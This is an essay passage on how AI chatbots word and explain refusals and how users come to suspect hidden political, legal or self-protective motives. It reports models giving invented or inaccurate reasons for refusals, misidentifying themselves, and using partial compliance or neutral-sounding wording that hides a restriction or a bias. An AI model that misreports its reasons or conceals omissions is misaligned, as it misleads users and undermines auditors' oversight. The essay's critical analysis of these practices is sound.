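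As an invented example, suppose 70 percent of users suspect a political motive behind a restriction when there is one, and 60 percent suspect it when there isn't. The company could try either soothing wording or an accurate statement of its reason.

| Reply | Suspect the motive when present | Suspect it when absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current wording | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Soothing wording | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
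| Accurate stated reason | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 refusals, 250 have a political motive. Using soothing wording or giving the accurate reason would each cut the number of mistaken suspicions from 450 to 150. But with soothing wording, 175 of the 250 people who met a political restriction would fail to suspect one, compared with 75 under the current wording or the accurate reason.

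The measure covers one motive at a time and requires knowing the real cause of each refusal. Researchers could know the cause if they built a test chatbot and wrote its rules. The experiments on refusal wording didn't measure either share, so judging the remedies below takes some guesswork.

### Replies that hide the restriction

Partial compliance annoys people less than other kinds of refusal, perhaps partly because it creates what Zheng and colleagues call an "illusion of compliance". Users who don't realise that anything is missing have no reason to suspect a political, safety or legal motive. Like soothing wording, partial compliance therefore lowers suspicion whatever the real motive is.

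A company could have its model give partial help and admit that it left something out. When Claude described how to make a drug injection safer but omitted the dose, it could have told the user that the omission was deliberate. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public set of rules for how the company's models should behave, similarly recommends that the model briefly explain why it can't answer in full, then give as much permitted help as possible. Zheng and colleagues did not test a reply that answered part of a question and admitted to leaving out the rest. Seeing the refusal would probably bring back some frustration, but users would know that a restriction existed.

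Neutral phrasing can hide a restriction too. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that asking models to be neutral reduced perceived slant, and a company could apply the same method to its refusals. Suppose a filter blocks criticism of politician A but allows criticism of politician B. A refusal with language about the subject's complexity and the range of views on it might seem less partisan than a curt one, but the filter would still protect A. An auditor should therefore run a paired-prompt test before and after any change of tone. If perceived slant falls while the gap in refusal rates stays the same, the company has only made its bias harder to see.

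### How should a chatbot refuse a request for song lyrics?

Suppose a user asks for the full lyrics of a recent pop song, and the chatbot refuses because of a copyright rule. It could call the request harmful, give no reason, or cite copyright.

Calling the request for lyrics harmful would probably mislead the user most. The user knows that the song plays on the radio and that licensed websites print the words. If the lyrics mention sex, drugs or politics, the user may decide that the company disapproves of them. The false reason would then encourage the user to suspect ideology and overlook the real motive, which was to protect the company.

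When a refusal gives no reason, users are left with whatever they already believed about the company. OpenAI's recommended reply to a request for song lyrics gives no reason. It apologises for not providing the full lyrics and offers an analysis of the song's themes. The rule is in the Model Spec under a heading about respecting creators and their rights, so a user could find the reason there but not in the conversation. The example doesn't follow OpenAI's more general advice to explain briefly why the model can't help.

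An assistant that cites copyright tells the user that the song's message isn't the problem and gives a reason the user can check. Checking matters because a company with a political motive could also blame copyright. Claude's rule, for example, exempts lyrics and poems published before 1929, so a user could ask for a poem from 1900 that is as rude or political as the song. If Claude recites it, that is evidence that copyright, rather than disapproval, explains the refusal.

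Even a copyright explanation can be inaccurate. Anthropic's rule covers single lines and some works whose American copyright has expired, so Claude would be wrong to say that the law forbids it to help with these. The blogger thezvi made a similar objection in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* to a rule against tips on getting away with shoplifting. Thezvi argued that such tips are generally legal in the United States, so if OpenAI's reason was to avoid looking bad, it should say so and "not pretend the law requires it".

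An accurate reply from Claude might be, "I don't reproduce song lyrics because of copyright. Anthropic's rule is stricter than the law, so it may block text you are free to copy." A user who suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself would still have good reason to think so. But the reply wouldn't show how much Anthropic also cared about songwriters.

Nobody seems to have tested these three replies against each other. Zheng and colleagues left copyright requests out of their study because they considered them "typically unambiguously harmful", though a fan who wants lyrics to sing along to would probably not see the request that way.

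### Can the model give the real reason?

A model often can't explain its own refusal accurately, as ChatGPT's reply about the blocked name David Mayer showed. Asking it to be more candid wouldn't solve this, because it might invent a more detailed reason.

A filter could provide the reason instead. When it blocks a question, it could send the app a code, and the app could display a sentence the company's staff wrote for that code. For Fable 5's biology filter, the sentence might have been, "Our biology filter stopped this question. The filter is broad and often blocks harmless requests." Everyone whose question the filter blocked would see the same explanation, so a reporter could hold the company to it.

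There is no such code when training has taught the model to decline, so the model can at best find a published rule that seems to apply. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks whether it is all right to enjoy erotica with a spouse, then asks why the chatbot won't write any. In the recommended reply, the model looks up the rules and explains that OpenAI currently prohibits explicit content but is considering whether to allow some. OpenAI rejects another reply in which the model defends the ban with general arguments about misuse.

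The recommended reply correctly presents the rule as OpenAI's choice, which could change. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI made that choice, so the user might still suspect prudishness or fear of bad publicity. The model can't resolve that suspicion unless OpenAI has published its reasons for the rule.

### What published rules can reveal

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes both a constitution for Claude and the system prompts for its consumer apps. In May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that public rules help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". Users who see only a refusal have trouble telling the two apart.

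When OpenAI announced an earlier revision of the rules, it wrote that they were meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. If a refusal doesn't match any published reason, the user has some grounds to suspect an error or a separate filter before a secret political rule.

Published rules can also confirm a suspicion. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, since revised, lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of three main goals. By OpenAI's account, users who thought self-protection influenced ChatGPT's rules were right. But OpenAI doesn't identify which rules serve that goal, so users still can't tell whether it explains a particular refusal.

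Users can learn more from a rule's exact wording than from its general goal, as the 1929 cutoff in Claude's instructions showed. Old versions matter too, since Willison needed one to tell that the passage on lyrics was new. Such changes would be much harder to spot if a company replaced its rules without keeping the old ones public.

OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec doesn't cover the whole product, which also includes monitoring and other layers, or contain every internal policy. The rules usually describe behaviour up to three months ahead of OpenAI's current models. Training can also go wrong or fail to prepare a model for an unusual request. If ChatGPT breaks a published rule, a user can't be sure whether the cause is a delay, a training mistake or a different rule.

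Publishing system prompts has a similar limitation. If xAI had published Grok's February 2025 instructions, anyone could have read the line about ignoring sources critical of Musk and Trump. But a published prompt doesn't show what a company has trained into the model, and readers have to trust that the published text matches the one in use.

OpenAI also lets some instructions stay secret. It tells its models not to follow a hidden instruction in a way that would mislead the user, unless someone has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should explain that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. A developer who wants to hide an embarrassing instruction could mark it as confidential. However, OpenAI promises not to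 use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in ChatGPT and its other consumer products.

There can be good reasons for secrecy. OpenAI points out that a detailed policy against revealing dangerous information may contain some of that information. A precise description of what triggers a biology filter would also help attackers get around it. But the company could still tell users that the filter covers most of virology, or that it often blocks harmless questions. Attackers would gain little from that, since they can already see that the filter has stopped them. The company could show the detailed triggers to auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

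Publishing a rule does little for users who never find it, and Anthropic's disclosure of its limit on AI development work was easy to miss. A refusal could link to the relevant rule so the user wouldn't have to search for it. The link would be most useful if the company also explained why it adopted the rule and how to tell whether the chatbot had applied it by mistake.

### Telling users that another system stepped in

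A notice about a filter or a change of model can prevent users from blaming the wrong system. Anthropic displayed one when a question went from Fable 5 to a weaker model. ChatGPT also labels some replies that come from GPT-5 because of safety routing, but people don't always believe the label.

In *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Diana (2025) complained that GPT-4o had started writing emotionally flat fiction. Another participant quoted OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care. A third replied that the phone app didn't show the switch and that the desktop site showed it only when the user hovered over a tiny icon. This person claimed to have screenshots of rerouted messages that were neither sensitive nor emotional, and concluded that OpenAI was trying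 to save resources.

This forum thread shows how a vague reason can make users more suspicious, though a single thread can't show how common the reaction was, and nobody there could verify why OpenAI had rerouted the messages. Someone who sees nothing sensitive in a message may reject the whole explanation, although an overly broad filter could also have caused the switch. A better notice would be visible without hovering, name the kind of risk detected, state that the system makes mistakes, and explain how to return to the chosen model. OpenAI would need to word it carefully, because some people would be upset to read that software had flagged them as being in distress.

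Asking the chatbot which model wrote a reply may not help. Nick Turley had told users that ChatGPT would tell them if asked, but according to the help page quoted in the thread, a model can misidentify itself and users should rely on the label. A user who followed Turley's advice could get a wrong answer and mistake it for a cover-up.

General disclaimers probably do less than notices about a specific reply. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer with 508 people reading a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Telling them that the chatbot's training data was uncertain had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. A permanent note that a chatbot "may decline some requests" might be just as easy to ignore.

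A notice can also change people's opinion of a chatbot without changing how they respond to it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found this with chatbots that flatter their users. The experiment measured trust and perceived objectivity separately from influence, such as whether people thought they should apologise after a conflict. A company testing notices about refusals should likewise ask separately whether users trust the chatbot and what they think caused the refusal.

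OpenAI has a stricter disclosure rule for restrictions required by local law. If the law makes ChatGPT leave out something OpenAI would otherwise allow, every affected reply must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. A user could then blame the government for the omission instead of assuming OpenAI had chosen it. But the rule doesn't mention informal pressure, such as a phone call from an official. Suzor and colleagues also note that a court can order a platform to remove content and not tell the user, so the lack of a notice doesn't prove that no government was involved.

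Companies could also tell people about important limits before they reach them. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study recommended this for mental health conversations. Someone who already knows that a chatbot doesn't advise on medication has less reason to see a refusal as a judgement about them.

### Settings and appeals

Some restrictions are matters of taste, and companies can let users change them. OpenAI's rules separate limits that nobody outside the company can override from defaults that users can change. For example, ChatGPT normally presents several sides of a political question, but a user can ask it to argue for only one. Letting users change a default should reduce the resentment that Brehm described, and it makes the default look less like an attempt to impose the company's views.

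Settings help only if the system follows them. ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o and then received replies from another model had good reason to distrust the menu. A company could also offer many choices about tone while keeping a biased political filter that users couldn't turn off. Users might then feel more in control and be less suspicious, even though the filter would be just as biased.

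A user shouldn't be able to switch off a filter that protects other people from biological weapons. Anthropic instead offers a version of Claude with looser limits to people and organisations it has vetted. If biologists learned of this option when they were refused, they could still object to the vetting, but they would have less reason to think Anthropic considered biology itself improper.

An appeal is too slow for most individual refusals, since a user can reword a question in seconds. Appeals make more sense for lasting restrictions, such as a blocked name, a suspended account or a filter that repeatedly interrupts someone's work. David Faber, for example, could have appealed to find out why ChatGPT wouldn't write his name. The reviewer should tell the user whether the restriction was a filter error or the company's decision, and explain the reason if the company chose it.

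Publishing the results of many appeals could help people who never file one. If reviewers overturned 900 of 1,000 appealed biology refusals, for example, users would know that the filter had blocked many harmless questions, although people with harmless questions are more likely to appeal. Users still wouldn't know why the company had chosen such a broad filter. Separate figures for politics, biology and copyright would be more useful than a single total, since users suspect different motives in each.

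An appeal may also require a reviewer to read a conversation the user considers private, so somebody who already worries about surveillance might prefer to leave the refusal unexplained. People who lose an appeal may remain suspicious however careful the reviewer was, because agreement with the outcome had the largest effect on legitimacy in the social media experiment.

### Can people check for themselves?

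In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave 254 ordinary people in the United States a tool for probing a chatbot and asked them to look for problematic, questionable or unfair responses. The participants held 551 conversations, mostly about subjects related to their everyday use, and flagged any problems they found. They often didn't find the problems they had expected.

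After the test, participants generally thought the chatbot was more trustworthy, whether or not they had detected a problem. Those who had trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag anything. The test seems to have reassured people whether or not the chatbot was fair, whereas a good test would worry them when it wasn't.

The result doesn't provide the two shares needed for the success measure, because the researchers asked about trustworthiness and not about hidden motives. Some of the increase in trust may also have been reasonable, since a person who expected serious bias and found one minor mistake could sensibly think better of the chatbot.

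The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many participants treated a few trick questions as an audit. They looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, but could overlook subtler bias. They also took a professional tone, quick replies and cited sources as signs of reliability.

Someone who asks a chatbot only a few questions can easily miss a large difference in refusal rates. Suppose it refuses 10 percent of questions about politician A and 30 percent of questions about politician B. A user who asks one question about each has a 63 percent chance of getting two answers and a 3 percent chance of getting two refusals, so about two times in three the chatbot will seem to treat the politicians equally. In another 7 percent of cases, it will refuse only the question about A and seem biased against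 A instead of B.

Tolsdorf and colleagues think people tend to see a chatbot's replies as deliberate and reasoned, even though the replies partly depend on chance. The same tendency could make an accidental refusal look like a company decision. The researchers call for better guidance for users. For refusals, that could mean teaching people to run simple paired-prompt tests. Few people would repeat the tests often enough, so professional auditors would still need to do most of the testing.

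*SpecEval* (2025), one such outside effort, evaluates whether models follow published behaviour rules. OpenAI has also released its own tests, designed to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible with a small number of examples. These tests make it harder for a company to publish an attractive rule and then ignore it. But a model could follow a rule perfectly even if the company had adopted that rule for an undisclosed reason.

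Auditors also need to know what happens to real users. Suzor and colleagues argue that removal totals aren't enough to hold a social media platform accountable, and that a company can publish them mainly to avoid stronger oversight. They want researchers to have detailed data to analyse by category. For a chatbot, each record could include the date, the model, the subject, the rule and whether the model or a separate filter refused. Without seeing the conversations, researchers could compare refusals about different politicians or find out whether a filter became stricter after a lawsuit, although they would still need other evidence to establish the motive.

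Even a careful audit may not persuade many users directly. The University of Maryland article suggests that people who have had a helpful experience may trust their own impression over an outside warning about bias. Someone whose question was blocked could likewise dismiss an audit that found no bias. Audits might have more influence on journalists and politicians, who help decide which accusations the public hears.

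### When the suspicion is correct

Candour can increase suspicion when the company has the motive that users suspect. In another example with invented figures, corporate self-protection is behind 25 percent of one company's refusals and 75 percent of a second company's. With the current wording and the soothing wording, users suspect this motive at the rates in the first table. With candid wording, 95 percent of users suspect it when it is present, because the company has admitted it, and 20 percent suspect it when it is absent.

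| Reply | Users who suspect the first company | Users who suspect the second company |
|---|---|---|
| Current wording | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| Soothing wording | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Candid wording | 39% | 76% |

Candid wording gives the best result on the success measure, with a difference of 0.75. Compared with the current wording, it reduces total suspicion of the first company but raises it for the second. Soothing wording produces the least suspicion for both. A company that tracked only how many users distrusted it would therefore choose soothing wording, and the company with more to admit would have even less reason to be candid.

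The risk of discovery gives companies some reason to be candid. Grok's hidden instruction and Anthropic's invisible limit both gave users reason to doubt more than the rule itself. Nobody has measured how often this distrust outweighs the benefit of hiding a motive. A company that expects its secret to last may take the risk.

Candour about mixed motives can mislead people in another way. Suppose Anthropic told users that it restricted lyrics both to respect songwriters and to avoid lawsuits. Shaklee and Fischhoff's results suggest that some people would accept the lawsuits as a sufficient explanation and dismiss the concern for songwriters. Leaving out the lawsuits would make Anthropic look better but would hide a motive users had good reason to suspect. Mentioning both would be more honest, even though some users would believe only one.

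A full explanation can also harm someone else. If OpenAI told users that ChatGPT had blocked a name because that person had complained about a false accusation, the explanation would draw attention to the accusation. OpenAI could instead say that it restricts some names after privacy requests or legal complaints, without revealing which applied. That would protect the people on the list and still count against the theory that the Rothschilds controlled it.

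Candour won't satisfy people who object to the motive itself. Google openly defended its aim of showing a range of people in Gemini's pictures, and critics could still think the aim was wrong. But they no longer had to guess whether Google had that aim, and could argue about its merits.
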